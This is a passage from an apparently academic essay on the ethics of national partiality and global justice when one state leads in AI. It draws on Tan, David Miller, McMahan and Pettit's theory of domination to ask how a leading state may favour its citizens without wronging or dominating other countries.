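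Either scheme could do much good, but neither would satisfy Tan by itself. Both rest on the assumption that the contributors own what they give. Tan accepts the philosopher Samuel Freeman's point that distributive justice concerns the rules that decide who owns what in the first place, as well as any later transfer. He would therefore also want to examine the patent, trade and migration rules under which companies and countries made their money. The windfall clause is also limited to company profits, so it would miss most of the 270 in the example if that share went to the fast country's workers, consumers and treasury.

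### Miller on the fruits of national choices

In a review of Miller's book *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, Akhtar (2009) writes that people may see someone who is starving as a blameless victim, or may wonder what the person could have done to prevent it. Miller thinks that nations, too, can be responsible for how they fare. According to *Does Global Egalitarianism Provide an Impractical and Unattractive Ideal of Justice?* (2008), he argues in the book that egalitarianism places unacceptable burdens on the most productive communities, undermines self-determination and gives countries less reason to take responsibility for their own fate.

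Miller's argument from self-determination starts from a world in which all nations are equal. They make different decisions about schools, saving, the environment and population, and soon become unequal. Restoring equality would mean repeatedly transferring resources from the nations that had become richer to those that had become poorer. Miller says this would undermine self-determination, which is partly a matter of choosing between different futures and living with the results, good or bad.

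One objection is that children would suffer for decisions made before their birth. Within a country, egalitarians could tax all inheritances at 100% and give every young adult the same grant. Miller replies that nothing similar is possible between nations, because they have no single moment of inheritance. If the world equalised wealth every 30 years, people who came of age in between would still start from unequal positions. He concludes that only a central authority that made nearly all important decisions for everybody could maintain equal opportunity throughout.

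Miller also doubts that anyone can say what equal opportunity means across cultures. Icelanders may have better schools and the Portuguese better beaches, and we have no shared standard for judging who is better off overall. In the growth example, an income of 134 might partly reflect a decision to keep human teachers and take long holidays. Miller admits that some comparisons are easy, such as the one between Niger and France, but he thinks our concern there may really be about poverty.

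Tan does not deny that nations can be responsible for what they do, but he replies that we cannot tell which gains come from a nation's own choices until we know whether it made them under fair rules. A country that invested wisely in AI deserves some credit, but if it also profited from a patent system that kept others out, its present income reflects both. Tan allows inequalities that come from people's choices within just institutions, so he does not need a central authority to correct every difference as it arises. A country that paid a global levy could still gain from good policy, just as a worker who pays income tax still gains from working longer.

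This answers Miller's worry about a central authority better than his worry about responsibility. A child born in the slow country in the fifth year had no say in her elders' vote for shorter hours. If their vote counts as her bad luck, almost the whole gap is luck for her generation, and national decisions can justify very little inequality. If it counts as a choice, she has to bear the consequences of a decision she did not make. Tan's principle concerns individuals, which suggests treating the vote as luck, but that leaves Miller's nations with much less responsibility than he wants them to have. A compromise might let national choices affect incomes while protecting children's education and health, though neither philosopher's principle determines exactly where to draw the line.

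In practice, Tan and Miller would often object to the same inequalities. Miller thinks that material inequality easily turns into inequality of power, which lets rich countries set the terms of trade and constrain what poor ones can do. He writes that there would be "nothing inherently reprehensible about global inequality" if the world could prevent this, but he expects that to be difficult or impossible. If a country became vastly richer through AI but gained no power over anyone, Miller would not object to the gap itself, though Tan might.

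### Favouring compatriots under unfair rules

By Tan's standards, no country lives under just global rules, and one passage in his 2006 article seems to forbid almost all favouritism towards compatriots until those rules are just. Tan writes that people must have an account of global justice and live up to its demands before they can fulfil their duties of justice to compatriots. On a strict reading, a leading state would have to stop funding AI for its own hospitals until the world had fair rules on patents, trade and migration.

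Tan does not accept this result. Near the end of the same article he calls justice "an ongoing quest", and says that demanding its full realisation first would rule out special concern altogether. He says people must instead do their fair share in promoting justice. For instance, a rich country may restrict immigration only if it also does its share to correct global inequality. The two passages are consistent if living up to the demands of justice in an unjust world means doing one's share to improve it.

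Applied to AI, Tan's view would let a leading state favour its citizens now if it also did its share to make the rules fairer. This condition is hard to apply because nobody can calculate a share without knowing the principle that determines it. Appiah's fair shares of aid had the same weakness, but the uncertainty is greater here because countries would have to agree on what counts as a just distribution as well as how to divide the burden.

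Delay also favours the richer side. In the growth example, the gap per person grows from 12 after one year to 85 after five and 270 after ten. A state that kept its whole gain while negotiations continued would have a strong reason to prolong them. Tan's condition would be more convincing if it required something from the beginning, such as annual payments into a fund that the parties could adjust once they agreed on the rules. He does not propose this, but merely promising to negotiate would hardly count as doing one's share.

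Money would not always be enough. A small rich country with no influence over trade law might do its share by paying, but a leading state helps to write that law. If it gave generously to a global fund while pressing for stricter patents, it would be relieving an inequality that it was also helping to create.

No court could force such a state to comply, but Tan regards enforcement as a separate problem from what justice demands. He points to the United Nations' target that developed countries give 0.7% of their GDP in aid, which one can regard as a requirement of justice even though most of them have missed it.

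A government still has some guidance despite the uncertainty about shares. If the two countries in the example divided their combined income equally, each would have about 270 per person. Leaving aside any debts for past wrongs, the fast country could spend that much on its own people with a fairly clear conscience, because few egalitarians would ask it to accept less than an equal share. Its claim to the remaining 135 is in doubt. To keep that money, the government would need to show that it came from the country's own choices under fair rules, or that the inequality benefited the slow country too. Its citizens' desire for the money would not be enough to justify keeping it.

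## Weights, floors and prohibitions as limits on national partiality

A government that knew exactly how much of its AI wealth was fairly its own would still need to know what it could do for its citizens at other people's expense. Philosophers have proposed three main limits on such favouritism. A government may count its citizens' interests more heavily than foreigners', but only by a finite amount. Or it may favour its citizens as much as it likes once every foreigner has certain basic rights or goods. Or it may favour them when it hands out benefits, but never harm foreigners for their sake.

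Most writers combine these limits, and an example shows why. Suppose a policy raises compatriots' well-being by 10 units and lowers foreigners' well-being by 15, measured on the same scale.

### Extra weight for compatriots

Suppose a policy would bring a country's citizens a benefit of 10 and do 15 units of harm to foreigners. A government that gives its citizens' interests a weight of 2 would count the benefit as 20 and go ahead, but with a weight of 1 it would not. The policy is acceptable at any weight above 1.5, the ratio of harm to benefit, so the verdict depends on the weight, and no philosopher has shown how to determine it.

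Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that people may give somewhat more weight to what matters from their own point of view than an impartial observer would. Jeff McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, doubts that this can justify favouring a nation. He argues that a mother has reason to put her son first because she is his mother, not because she happens to care more about him. If caring more were enough, racists could defend their preferences in the same way.

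McMahan adds that a point of view cannot easily explain duties, and nationalists think that people have a duty to favour their compatriots. In the example, if the weight of 2 is only a permission, the government may also give up the 10 units so that foreigners keep their 15, but if it is a duty, doing so would wrong its own citizens. In later essays Scheffler treated valued relationships as sources of duties, but he also took seriously an objection on behalf of outsiders. When people who are already well off owe one another more, each gains a claim to the others' help on top of their existing advantages. Citizens of a leading state, for example, would have both the best AI and the first claim to it.

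Thomas Hurka (1997), in *The Justification of National Partiality*, asks whether favouring compatriots is more like favouring one's family or one's race. He bases partiality on a shared history in which people have benefited each other, benefited others together or suffered together. Compatriots have such a history, but they are much less close than relatives, so he defends only a moderate preference for them. McMahan also places the nation between the family and the race. He rejects the idea that compatriots deserve preference because they share a national character, since some of them lack it and many foreigners have it. He thinks compatriots' obligations to one another come from fair play between people who cooperate and from gratitude to the nation for its language, culture and institutions.

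Appiah's argument from shared coercion left it unclear why living under the same laws should lead citizens to favour one another. In *Cosmopolitan Respect and Patriotic Concern* (1998), the American philosopher Richard Miller answers that citizens help to impose laws on their poorer compatriots, and would show them too little respect if they did not also give them good reason to accept those laws. He concludes that citizens should usually give the needs of disadvantaged compatriots priority when spending taxes, even over greater needs abroad. This strong preference applies to aid from public funds and does not permit harming foreigners.

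Giving extra weight to national interests does not by itself set a fixed limit on foreign losses. With a weight of 2, a national gain of 10 justifies any foreign loss below 20, and a gain of 1,000 justifies any loss below 2,000. If AI brings enormous gains, a government could use them to justify enormous losses elsewhere. A foreign loss of 15 units also counts the same whether it is a slight inconvenience to a million people or the deaths of a few.

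One could respond by limiting where the weight applies. Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, argues that national partiality holds only in some contexts or for some goods. A government might then count its citizens double when it allocates research grants, but count everyone equally when lives are at stake. This is more plausible than a single multiplier, though most of the protection for foreigners would then come from the exceptions.

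### A floor under everyone

Suppose instead that nobody's well-being may fall below 50. If the policy's whole loss of 15 falls on a foreigner who has 100, that person still has 85 and the government may proceed. If it falls on someone who has 60, that person drops to 45, and the government must not proceed even if its citizens would gain 1,000. A floor can also require the government to help. If a foreigner is already at 40 and the government could raise them to 50, it may not leave them there.

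Floors usually consist of rights or needs, not points on a scale. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, David Miller (2005) argues that citizens may favour one another only if they respect human rights and deal fairly with foreigners. He divides the duty to respect human rights into four parts: not to violate the rights oneself, to secure them for the people in one's care, to stop others from violating them, and to step in when the people responsible have failed. These duties differ greatly in force. On his account, a leading state that destroyed a foreign clinic would do something much worse than one that failed to replace a clinic the local government had neglected.

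Stephen Nathanson's moderate patriotism is less exact and sets no numerical floor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009), his patriot would fight for the country only in a just war, and concern for human beings in general can override concern for compatriots. Famine and untreated disease are obvious cases where this might happen.

A floor protects the worst off well but hardly protects anyone else. With a floor of 50, a government could reduce a foreigner from 100 to 51 for a trivial national gain, but could not reduce someone from 51 to 49. The citizens of a rich ally would therefore have almost no protection. A floor also does not settle how much each rich state must contribute when several could help, which is the problem of fair shares again.

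### Harming and failing to help

McMahan thinks people may show less partiality when preventing harm than when giving benefits, and less still when causing harm. A parent may buy their own child an expensive present even if the money would do more good for poorer children. Most people think a parent may also save their own child from death instead of two strangers. But a parent may not kill an innocent child to obtain organs for two children of their own. McMahan expects the restrictions to be tighter for nations, because the bond between compatriots is weaker than that between parent and child.

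Philosophers disagree about whether a state may show any partiality to its own citizens when it causes harm. Hurka thinks it may, at least in war. He imagines a father who can stop his daughter's attacker only with a grenade that will also kill bystanders. Hurka believes the father may throw it even if more than one bystander dies, though he may not kill as many people as he could leave unsaved in order to rescue her. On this view, a government may likewise give its own civilians somewhat more weight than the enemy civilians it kills unintentionally. If the weight fell from 2 to 1.2, the 10 units in the example would count as 12 and no longer justify a loss of 15.

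Lefkowitz (2009), in *Partiality and Weighing Harm to Non-Combatants*, replies that the father is a poor model for a government. We may excuse a desperate parent without thinking that the act was right. A closer comparison is a New York policeman who could save one American by a method that would also kill three German tourists. Lefkowitz thinks the policeman obviously may not do this. He adds that the policeman's office does not make it permissible, citing the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who observed that it would be bizarre if people could escape a moral prohibition by having officials act for them.

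David Miller defends partiality but agrees with Lefkowitz about harm. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for a bystander's compatriot, and the bystander could switch it to a track where it would kill a foreigner. Miller says the bystander may not switch it for the compatriot's sake. If it is right to divert a trolley so that one person dies instead of ten, it is right whatever their nationalities. Miller's rule therefore forbids counting nationality as a reason for harming foreigners, which amounts to using a weight of 1, but it does not forbid every harm to them.

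The organ case supports a stricter limit, because the parent would be using the child's death as a means, and saving more people does not make that acceptable. Many people would say the same about a state that deliberately killed foreigners to obtain something its citizens needed. Nathanson (2009), in *Patriotism, War, and the Limits of Permissible Partiality*, treats the immunity of civilians from attack as an absolute constraint on what people may do for their country.

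When harm is only a side effect, whether it is permissible usually depends on how much harm is done. McMahan (2024), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza, 2023–2024*, accepts that special relations can justify limited unintended harm to innocent people. But he argues that someone who saves one person with a grenade that kills 100 bystanders acts wrongly, even if they did not intend those deaths and took every precaution.

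Lefkowitz seems to have a stronger argument than Hurka, since a government is more like the policeman than the father. The disagreement matters less for AI policy than it might appear, because Hurka's cases involve defending people from an attacker. They do not support a government that harms foreigners to make its citizens richer or healthier.

A prohibition on harm also needs an account of which harms it covers. If a company sells a better AI model and its foreign competitors lose 15 units of profit, few people would say it had done anything forbidden. The prohibition has to concern wrongful harms, such as destroying people's property or violating their basic rights. Pogge applies it much more widely in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), arguing that rich countries harm the world's poor by imposing economic rules that foreseeably keep many people in poverty when better rules are possible.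 On his view, people may favour compatriots when they give help, but their duty not to harm is equally strong towards everyone. His critics reply that poor countries might be even poorer without the existing rules. Both claims can be true, because Pogge compares the existing rules with better ones, while his critics compare them with having no rules at all.

### Two hospital cases

A leading state has developed an AI system that diagnoses diseases, but has only enough computing power to serve either its own hospitals or foreign ones. Its citizens would gain 10 units of benefit from the system, and foreign patients would gain 15. The state chooses to serve its own hospitals.

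In another case, a foreign hospital already has a working system of its own. The state's intelligence agency breaks into it to copy medical records that will improve care at home, and the break-in disables it. Compatriots again gain 10 units and foreign patients lose 15.

In either case, the foreign patients may or may not have other good care. The table shows whether the state may act under each limit on its own.

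| What the state does | Weight of 2 | Floor | Prohibition on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to share, and patients have other good care | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Declines to share, and patients lack basic care | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disables the system, and patients have other good care | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disables the system, and patients lack basic care | Yes | No | No |

A weight of 2 permits everything, even depriving sick people of their only care. Reducing the weight to 1 would forbid everything, even refusing to share with patients who already have good doctors, and a moderate cosmopolitan would probably find that too strict. Without a floor, the state could ignore patients who have no care at all. A prohibition is also needed because a state that respected the floor could still sabotage a rich country's hospitals, as long as the patients had somewhere else to go.

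The most defensible view is therefore that the floor and the prohibition rule out certain policies, and that compatriots' interests get extra weight only in choosing among the rest. This is close to David Miller's position. Appiah objected to giving moral claims automatic priority over personal ones, but his example was a broken lunch date, and disabling a hospital is far more serious.

Some policies are hard to place in the table. Suppose the patients lack basic care partly because the leading state insisted on patent rules that stop their country from building a cheaper system. Pogge could then say the state has helped cause their situation, not merely withheld aid. Or suppose the state keeps its own system at home and also pressures a company in a third country not to sell the hospital a substitute. The hospital loses help it would otherwise have received, which seems closer to sabotage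 than to a refusal to share.

The reason for disabling the system can also matter. If criminals had taken over the hospital's servers and were using them to shut down the leading state's ambulance network, the state would be defending people against an attack. Hurka would then allow it some preference for its own citizens, though it would still have to minimize the harm to the patients.

### Power that has harmed nobody

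Now suppose the state acquires more computing power and gives every foreign hospital free access to its diagnostic system. It runs the system on its own servers and can switch it off in any country at any time. Foreign patients gain 15 units, and compatriots gain 10 because data from abroad improve the system for them too.

None of the limits gives anyone a reason to object. The weights make no difference because everybody gains. The system lifts some patients above the floor and pushes nobody below it, and the state has harmed no one. Yet a few years later, a foreign government that wants to tax the leading state's companies will have to consider what might happen to its hospitals. It may drop the idea even if the leading state makes no threat and doesn't know about the tax.

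One could try to count this power as a risk of future harm. If there is a 2% chance that the state will switch the system off, and foreigners would lose 200 units if it did, their expected loss is 4 (0.02 × 200), well below the 15 they gain. The expected loss falls as the state becomes more trustworthy, although its power to switch the system off stays the same.

A defender of floors could add self-government to the list of basic entitlements, as Appiah does. But the foreign parliament in this case could still satisfy that floor, because it meets, votes and passes the laws it chooses, even though it has quietly softened some of them in advance.

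Two older ideas address the problem more directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Orwell thought nationalists want power and prestige for their nation, whereas patriots are devoted to a way of life they don't want to impose on others. McMahan hopes nations will become more like modern families. Aristocratic families and clans once fought each other for territory and power. Most families in Western countries no longer do, though their members are as partial to one another as ever.

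Orwell and McMahan both suggest that people can love their country without wanting it to have power over others. Whether they want that power is a separate question from how heavily its citizens' interests should count. Even a strict cosmopolitan who gave everyone a weight of 1 would approve of the free hospital system, because 25 units of benefit with no losses is a good result on any weighting.

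## When a powerful state dominates weaker ones

Moderate cosmopolitans often object to one country's power over another, but they seldom define that power. Appiah contrasts decrees with conversation, and David Miller worries that rich countries will use their wealth to constrain poor ones. We can't tell from these remarks when ordinary influence becomes domination, or whether a state can wrong other countries by holding a power it never uses. Both questions arise in the case of the free hospital system.

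Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, has answered both in detail. He did much to revive republicanism, a tradition that runs from ancient Rome to the American Revolution and is unrelated to the modern US Republican Party. Republicans define freedom as the absence of a master. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could stop him at will.

In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit applied this idea to relations between states. He placed his ideal between cosmopolitan justice, which he considered utopian, and bare non-intervention. According to Wood's *Republican International Relations* (2015), he also believes that states have special responsibilities to their own citizens, which brings him close to the moderate cosmopolitans on this point. They can borrow his account of domination without accepting the rest of his theory.

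### Control and alien control

Pettit begins with control in general. One party has some control over another's choice if it wants the other to choose a certain way, and its actions or mere presence make that choice more likely. Such control is common and often harmless. For example, a government that sends scientists to warn its neighbour about a new virus hopes to change the neighbour's policy, and does nothing wrong if it succeeds.

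Control becomes alien when it removes, replaces or misrepresents someone's options and that person cannot check it. A navy that closes a neighbour's port removes an option. Pettit's *The Globalized Republican Ideal* gives economic sanctions as an example of replacement, because they replace the option of annexing a territory with the option of annexing it and paying the economic cost. Lies and bluffs misrepresent options. A state that believes a bluff will think a choice has worse consequences than it does.

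Alien control can take three forms. The most obvious is interference, in which the stronger party blocks, penalises or deceives the weaker one. In invigilation, the stronger party watches the weaker one's choices and stands ready to interfere if it dislikes them. In intimidation, the weaker party changes its choice out of fear, before anyone interferes. The government that dropped its tax in the hospital example was intimidated, though nobody had threatened it.

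Pettit treats two other kinds of influence as harmless. The first is reasoned influence, which means offering arguments or information that the recipient can freely reject. The second is interference that the affected party can stop. If a country asks a foreign security agency to block suspicious traffic on its networks, and can end the arrangement at any time, the agency interferes constantly but does not dominate the country. Pettit compares someone in the agency's position to a person with power of attorney.

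### A worked example

Suppose a leading state wants a smaller country to back a treaty on AI. Left to itself, the country would back the treaty with probability 0.4. The leading state's involvement raises this to 0.7, so the leading state has some control over the decision. Whether this is alien control depends on how the leading state raised the probability.

The whole 0.3 is alien control if the country is afraid of losing the AI services that its ministries use, and none of it is if the leading state's diplomats simply had good arguments. An offer that the country can refuse is not alien control either. The leading state might promise to help build a data centre in return for support, but a country that declined would be no worse off than before, because its existing options would be unchanged.

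Invigilation could produce the same figure without anyone in the smaller country noticing. Suppose the leading state's intelligence agency reads the cabinet's messages. If the cabinet turns against the treaty, the agency will spread false reports about it, which will reverse the decision half the time. If the cabinet would support the treaty by itself in 40% of cases, the total probability of support is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. In that 40% of cases, no investigator would find evidence of interference. Pettit would still say that the country was under alien control, because the agency would have stepped in if the cabinet had decided differently.

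Real influence usually has several causes. If arguments account for 0.1 of the increase and fear for 0.2, only the 0.2 is alien control. Nobody could measure this split in practice, because nobody can observe what the country would have done if left to itself. The numbers mainly illustrate that two countries can respond to a leading state in the same way while only one of them is dominated.

It can also be hard to tell an offer from a threat. Suppose the smaller country has run its tax system on the leading state's models for ten years, and the leading state will renew the contract only if the country backs the treaty. Renewal is a generous gift compared with having no AI at all, but without it the country would suffer a serious loss of services it now relies on. Appiah's remark that a routine kindness can become a responsibility supports judging the proposal against what the country already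 has, which makes it closer to a threat.

Poverty creates a similar problem. Wood argues that a contract can leave the weaker party dominated even if it consents, unless it has a suitable alternative. A government that could not keep its hospitals open without a deal is hardly free to refuse it. Whether a country can refuse an offer therefore depends on the country's circumstances as well as the offer's terms, and a country that could easily have refused AI services a few years ago might not be able to now.

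### Why dominating a state wrongs its citizens

Moral cosmopolitans care about people, so they need a reason to care whether one state dominates another. Pettit shares this starting point. He is concerned about how domination affects the individuals in whose name the dominated state acts, and he sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body, such as a state, in itself.

Pettit begins with the relationship between a state and its own citizens. A state makes laws and uses force against people who break them, so it would dominate its citizens if it could do this as it pleased. Citizens avoid domination only if they control the state on terms that they all accept, though they need not get their way every time. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for citizens who lose a political argument, such as people who learn that the government will build a prison in their neighbourhood. If they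 can reasonably regard the decision as bad luck, and have no reason to see a hostile or partial will behind it, the state does not dominate them.

If a foreign power can stop the state from passing certain laws, the citizens no longer fully control their government, because it also has to satisfy someone they did not elect and cannot dismiss. In the hospital example, voters might replace the ministers who dropped the tax, but the new ministers would depend on the same foreign servers. The voters could hardly call this tough luck in Pettit's sense, since the tax failed because of what another state might do. Dominating a state that represents its people therefore makes each of them less free.

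This argument allows some outside limits on a state. Pettit distinguishes constraints that a country accepts by signing a treaty from constraints that outsiders impose. He also thinks that peoples should be free from domination only in a common range of choices that all of them can exercise at once, which he calls sovereign liberties. A state has no sovereign liberty to coerce its neighbours or take more than its share of the world's fish. So a leading state could not complain of domination if common rules prevented it from using its AI to dictate other countries' laws.

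The argument is weaker when the state under pressure does not represent its people. If a dictator already ignores the people, foreign pressure on the dictator takes little control away from them. Pettit holds that only representative states have a claim against outside domination. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, argues that even an unrepresentative state's people suffer when outsiders dominate it.

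### The benevolent hegemon

Pettit, unlike some people, is not content with a benevolent hegemon, a supreme state that treats all others kindly. His objection applies even if the state's public strongly opposes bullying other countries and its leaders have no wish to do so. He observes that a benevolent colonial government could give its subjects good laws and protect them from one another, but only because it chose to, and the subjects could not make it continue.

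This rests on Pettit's view that freedom, unlike pleasure, requires not only that things go well but that they would still go well if other people became hostile or indifferent. A person who escapes interference only because everyone happens to be friendly is lucky, but lacks the security that Pettit thinks freedom requires. He applies the same reasoning to aid, warning that a state acting alone to help a poor people may leave them dependent on its goodwill.

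One could object that this gives too much weight to remote possibilities. If the leading state is almost certain to remain kind, a foreign patient may reasonably care more about the free diagnosis than about what the state could do in theory. This objection has some merit. A country facing an epidemic might sensibly accept temporary dependence to save its people, and Pettit's theory doesn't show that freedom from domination outweighs every other good.

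But the leading state may not stay kind, particularly if its AI lead lasts a long time. If each of its elections had only an independent 5% chance of bringing a hostile government to power, and foreign countries had no vote, the chance of at least one hostile government over ten elections would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Even if the danger were zero, Pettit would still object that foreigners' freedom depended on the leading state's good character. This objection will not persuade someone who counts only welfare. It should worry moderate cosmopolitans more, since Appiah and the later Nussbaum both think people are entitled to govern themselves, and people should not have to receive as a favour what they are entitled to.

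### Eye contact and straight talk

No country can remove every danger of interference, so Pettit needs a standard for how much protection is enough. For individuals, he proposes the "eyeball test". People have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test does not require equal wealth. A tenant may be much poorer than her landlord and still pass if the law secures her lease and she can argue with him about the heating without risking her home.

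Pettit's test of freedom between persons is whether they can look one another in the eye. For peoples, he offers a "straight-talk test" instead. They are free in relation to one another if their representatives can speak frankly and deal openly. Negotiators may still bargain and keep their tactics to themselves, but none should have to plead like a supplicant or be allowed to talk like a master. Pettit concedes that this test is less vivid and persuasive than the one for persons.

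A minister from the smaller country might think the AI treaty would ruin her country's software firms. If she can say so at the summit and hold out for better terms, her country may pass the test even though its own AI is years behind. Her country fails if she praises the treaty in public because her government's computers run on the leading state's models.

A minister's tone alone does not show whether a leading state dominates her country. A brave minister might speak frankly despite serious danger, and a timid one might flatter a state that could not harm her country. Pettit's eyeball test depends on whether people have reason for fear, and the straight-talk test should be read the same way. We therefore have to know what the leading state could do and what would stop it, and speeches are at best a starting point for finding out.

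The answer may also differ from subject to subject. Wood notes that domination can cover a limited range of choices, as when an employer dominates workers on the job but has no special power over them elsewhere. A country might speak frankly to the leading state about fishing or migration but be very careful when discussing its laws on AI.

### Does every large lead dominate?

Wood takes Pettit's theory further than Pettit does. A large republic dominates a much smaller neighbor if it could interfere without penalty, even if it never would. Wood sees only two ways to end this domination. Either all states become roughly equal in power, so that none can impose its will on another, or a global sovereign protects the weak from the strong. Under the existing system of states, this reasoning would condemn every large lead in AI, however the leading state behaved.

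Wood then argues that equal power is neither achievable nor desirable. The Scottish writer Andrew Fletcher thought that a country could defend itself with forts in mountain passes, which would be useless for attacking anyone else. Wood replies that modern weapons are rarely useful only for defence. A country with secure fixed defences could send its tanks and aircraft abroad with less fear of attack at home, and much cyber-defence research is just as useful for offence. Military equality would not prevent economic pressure either. To make states equal in every respect, someone would have to break up the large ones, and doing so would dominate the people who wanted to keep their country whole.

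Wood finds Kant's voluntary league inadequate because its members could leave whenever they liked, and nobody could force a powerful one to respect the rest. He concludes that republicans must work towards a minimal world state with its own armed forces. It would protect the rights of its member states and keep them out of extreme poverty, but leave other matters to them. Without it, he says, the only free people would be those lucky enough to live in a republic that could defend itself against any enemy. This result is uncomfortable because it would give every republic a reason to want to be the strongest.

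Pettit avoids the dilemma by treating domination as a matter of degree. In the extreme case, one party can interfere at no cost and without difficulty or opposition. As cost and opposition grow, its power over the other shrinks. Suppose a leading state would gain 10 units if a smaller country repealed a law. If cutting off AI services would cost the leading state only 1 unit in lost sales, little protects the smaller country. If other states would retaliate and raise the cost to 12, the threat no longer pays. The technical lead is the same in both cases, but the domination is much greater in the first. (The protection is still limited, because the leading state might go ahead if it stood to gain 50.)

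Wood could accept all this and still say that reducing domination is different from ending it. He grants that a league would bring the world closer to freedom, since a state that bullied others might lose prestige, but he objects that it offers no guarantee.

It is doubtful, though, that his world state could offer one. Its armed forces could overpower any single member, so Wood has to explain why it would not become a master itself. He answers that the members could contest its decisions through courts, protests and the media. That would work only if the world state had reason to give way when they objected. But if the members could make a sovereign with its own army give way, they might also be able to restrain a leading state by acting together. A large lead therefore need not amount to full domination if the members have some collective power, and if they have none, the world state is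 dangerous too.

Wood's argument is much stronger against a decisive strategic advantage. A state that had one would have little to fear from the others' combined opposition, so the deterrents that normally reduce domination would almost disappear. For the same reason, it could probably ignore a world state that did not control its AI. Pettit's view that domination comes in degrees is therefore compatible with one state being ahead, but it does not justify a lead that nobody can resist.

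### Leadership without domination

History suggests that some very unequal relationships between states involve much less domination than others. Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, uses Pettit's theory to tell them apart. Scholars of international relations had often classified dominant states as benevolent or coercive by how far weaker states consented to their leadership. Lanoszka thinks they should ask instead whether the weaker state is at the stronger one's mercy. A weak state may consent only because it has no choice, and even a leader that other states willingly follow may sometimes threaten them.

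Lanoszka's extreme case is Mytilene, a Greek city that revolted against the Athenian empire in 428 BC. After crushing the revolt, the Athenians debated whether to massacre the defeated population. They cancelled the planned massacre, but he argues that this did not change the relationship between the two cities. If anything, it made the relationship clearer, because Mytilene's survival had depended on how the Athenians felt when they voted.

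Lanoszka contrasts two relationships from the early Cold War, the Soviet Union's with its Eastern European satellites and the United States' with Western Europe. Eastern European leaders made some decisions of their own but depended on Moscow for their political survival. The United States also used pressure, but largely in ways that Western European governments wanted. The historian Geir Lundestad called the American role an "empire by invitation", and Lanoszka likens it to Pettit's power of attorney.

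In a later version of the argument, Lanoszka adds that a weaker state in a hierarchy without domination can leave peacefully and by its own decision. During the Cold War, Soviet forces overthrew Hungary's government within days of its announcement in November 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact. By contrast, the United States withdrew its troops from France after France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966 and told them to go.

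The United States sometimes coerced other countries too. In the same month as the Soviet invasion of Hungary, it put heavy financial pressure on Britain to withdraw from Egypt, which British forces had invaded with France and Israel. On Pettit's view, Britain had no sovereign liberty to invade another country, so stopping the invasion need not have wronged the British people. But the United States alone decided when to apply the pressure, and it could have used the same power over the pound for a worse purpose. It often treated Latin American countries more harshly. A leading state may therefore dominate some countries and not others, or dominate a country only on some questions.

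With AI, countries would have to be able to leave in practice. A treaty might let any country stop using the leading state's models with a month's notice, but this would mean little if the country's hospitals couldn't work without them. France could send American troops home because it had its own army and, by then, its own nuclear weapons.

Lanoszka admits that domination would be hard to measure, since it is a status and not an event researchers can count. A leading state and a dependent one could honestly disagree about their relationship. It seems reasonable to give more weight to the dependent state's view, because it bears the consequences if the leading state is wrong about itself.

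### Domination without a dominator

The philosopher Mark Rigstad thinks Pettit's account leaves out much of what is wrong with the world order. In his view, Pettit looks for identifiable agents who impose domination deliberately or negligently, and so has trouble accounting for domination that comes from the structure of global society. Rigstad also argues that Pettit exaggerates how separate peoples are and overvalues the self-sufficiency of states.

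AI could easily produce the situation that worries him. A small country might buy AI services from five competing foreign firms. No firm is indispensable, and no foreign government can give orders to all five. The country's parliament considers a law that would make AI companies pay for the harm their products cause. Each firm decides separately that it would rather leave than accept the risk, and the parliament drops the law. It has lost the same kind of freedom as the parliament that feared for its hospitals, but no single party had power over it.

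Pettit briefly discusses structures. He says that domination can exist only between agents, whether individual or corporate, but that some social structures make it easier. He calls living under such structures "structural domination" and thinks that changing the structures first will often be the best way to relieve domination by agents. This account would cover trade rules that left a country with a single supplier. It is less helpful with the five firms, because the structure there restricts the parliament without giving anyone power over it.

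Others also give structure a larger role. *Domination and Global Political Justice* (Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore, 2015) describes domination as both a personal relation and a structural phenomenon that provides the context for relations of power. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) distinguishes the power someone has in a single episode from domination, which has a structural dimension. Many republicans, including Pettit, tend to say that a robber who points a gun at someone in a park dominates the victim, because the victim is at the robber's mercy. Gädeke thinks they are misled by looking only at the interaction between the two people. By analogy, a state that broke into a foreign network once would have done wrong, but its position would be quite different from that of a state whose control over other countries' networks was a settled part of how the world worked.

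Rigstad's objection is persuasive against any theory that treats domination by agents as the only injustice between countries. It is weaker against a moderate cosmopolitan, who can also use Tan's account of unfair rules. Tan can criticise a patent system or a trade agreement without identifying a dominator. In the case of the five firms, he could ask who wrote the rules that let them avoid paying for the harm they cause, and whether the small country had any say. If the leading state wrote those rules to benefit its own companies, it would bear some responsibility for the parliament's retreat even though it had never threatened anyone.

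## Which AI policies leave other countries free

A lead in AI could give a state control over other countries through military superiority, faster economic growth or their dependence on its technology. Any of these might let it interfere in their choices, watch them while standing ready to interfere, or make them afraid to displease it. Pettit calls these the three forms of alien control. Whether a policy leaves other countries free depends on how much of this power it creates and what they can do about it.

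### From a lead to control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of military superiority. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overcome nuclear deterrence as well. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so subnuclear dominance would be enough to control most of the others, except those a nuclear ally was willing to defend.

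Hendrycks and colleagues argue that economic power may also come to depend on how many AI chips a country has, because a large collection of AI agents can rival a skilled workforce. Wealth gives a country power over others only indirectly, for example when a rich state can survive a trade war that would ruin its partner. A large enough lead in wealth would normally take years to build. In the earlier example of growth at 15% and 3%, the faster-growing country was three times as rich as the slower one after a decade.

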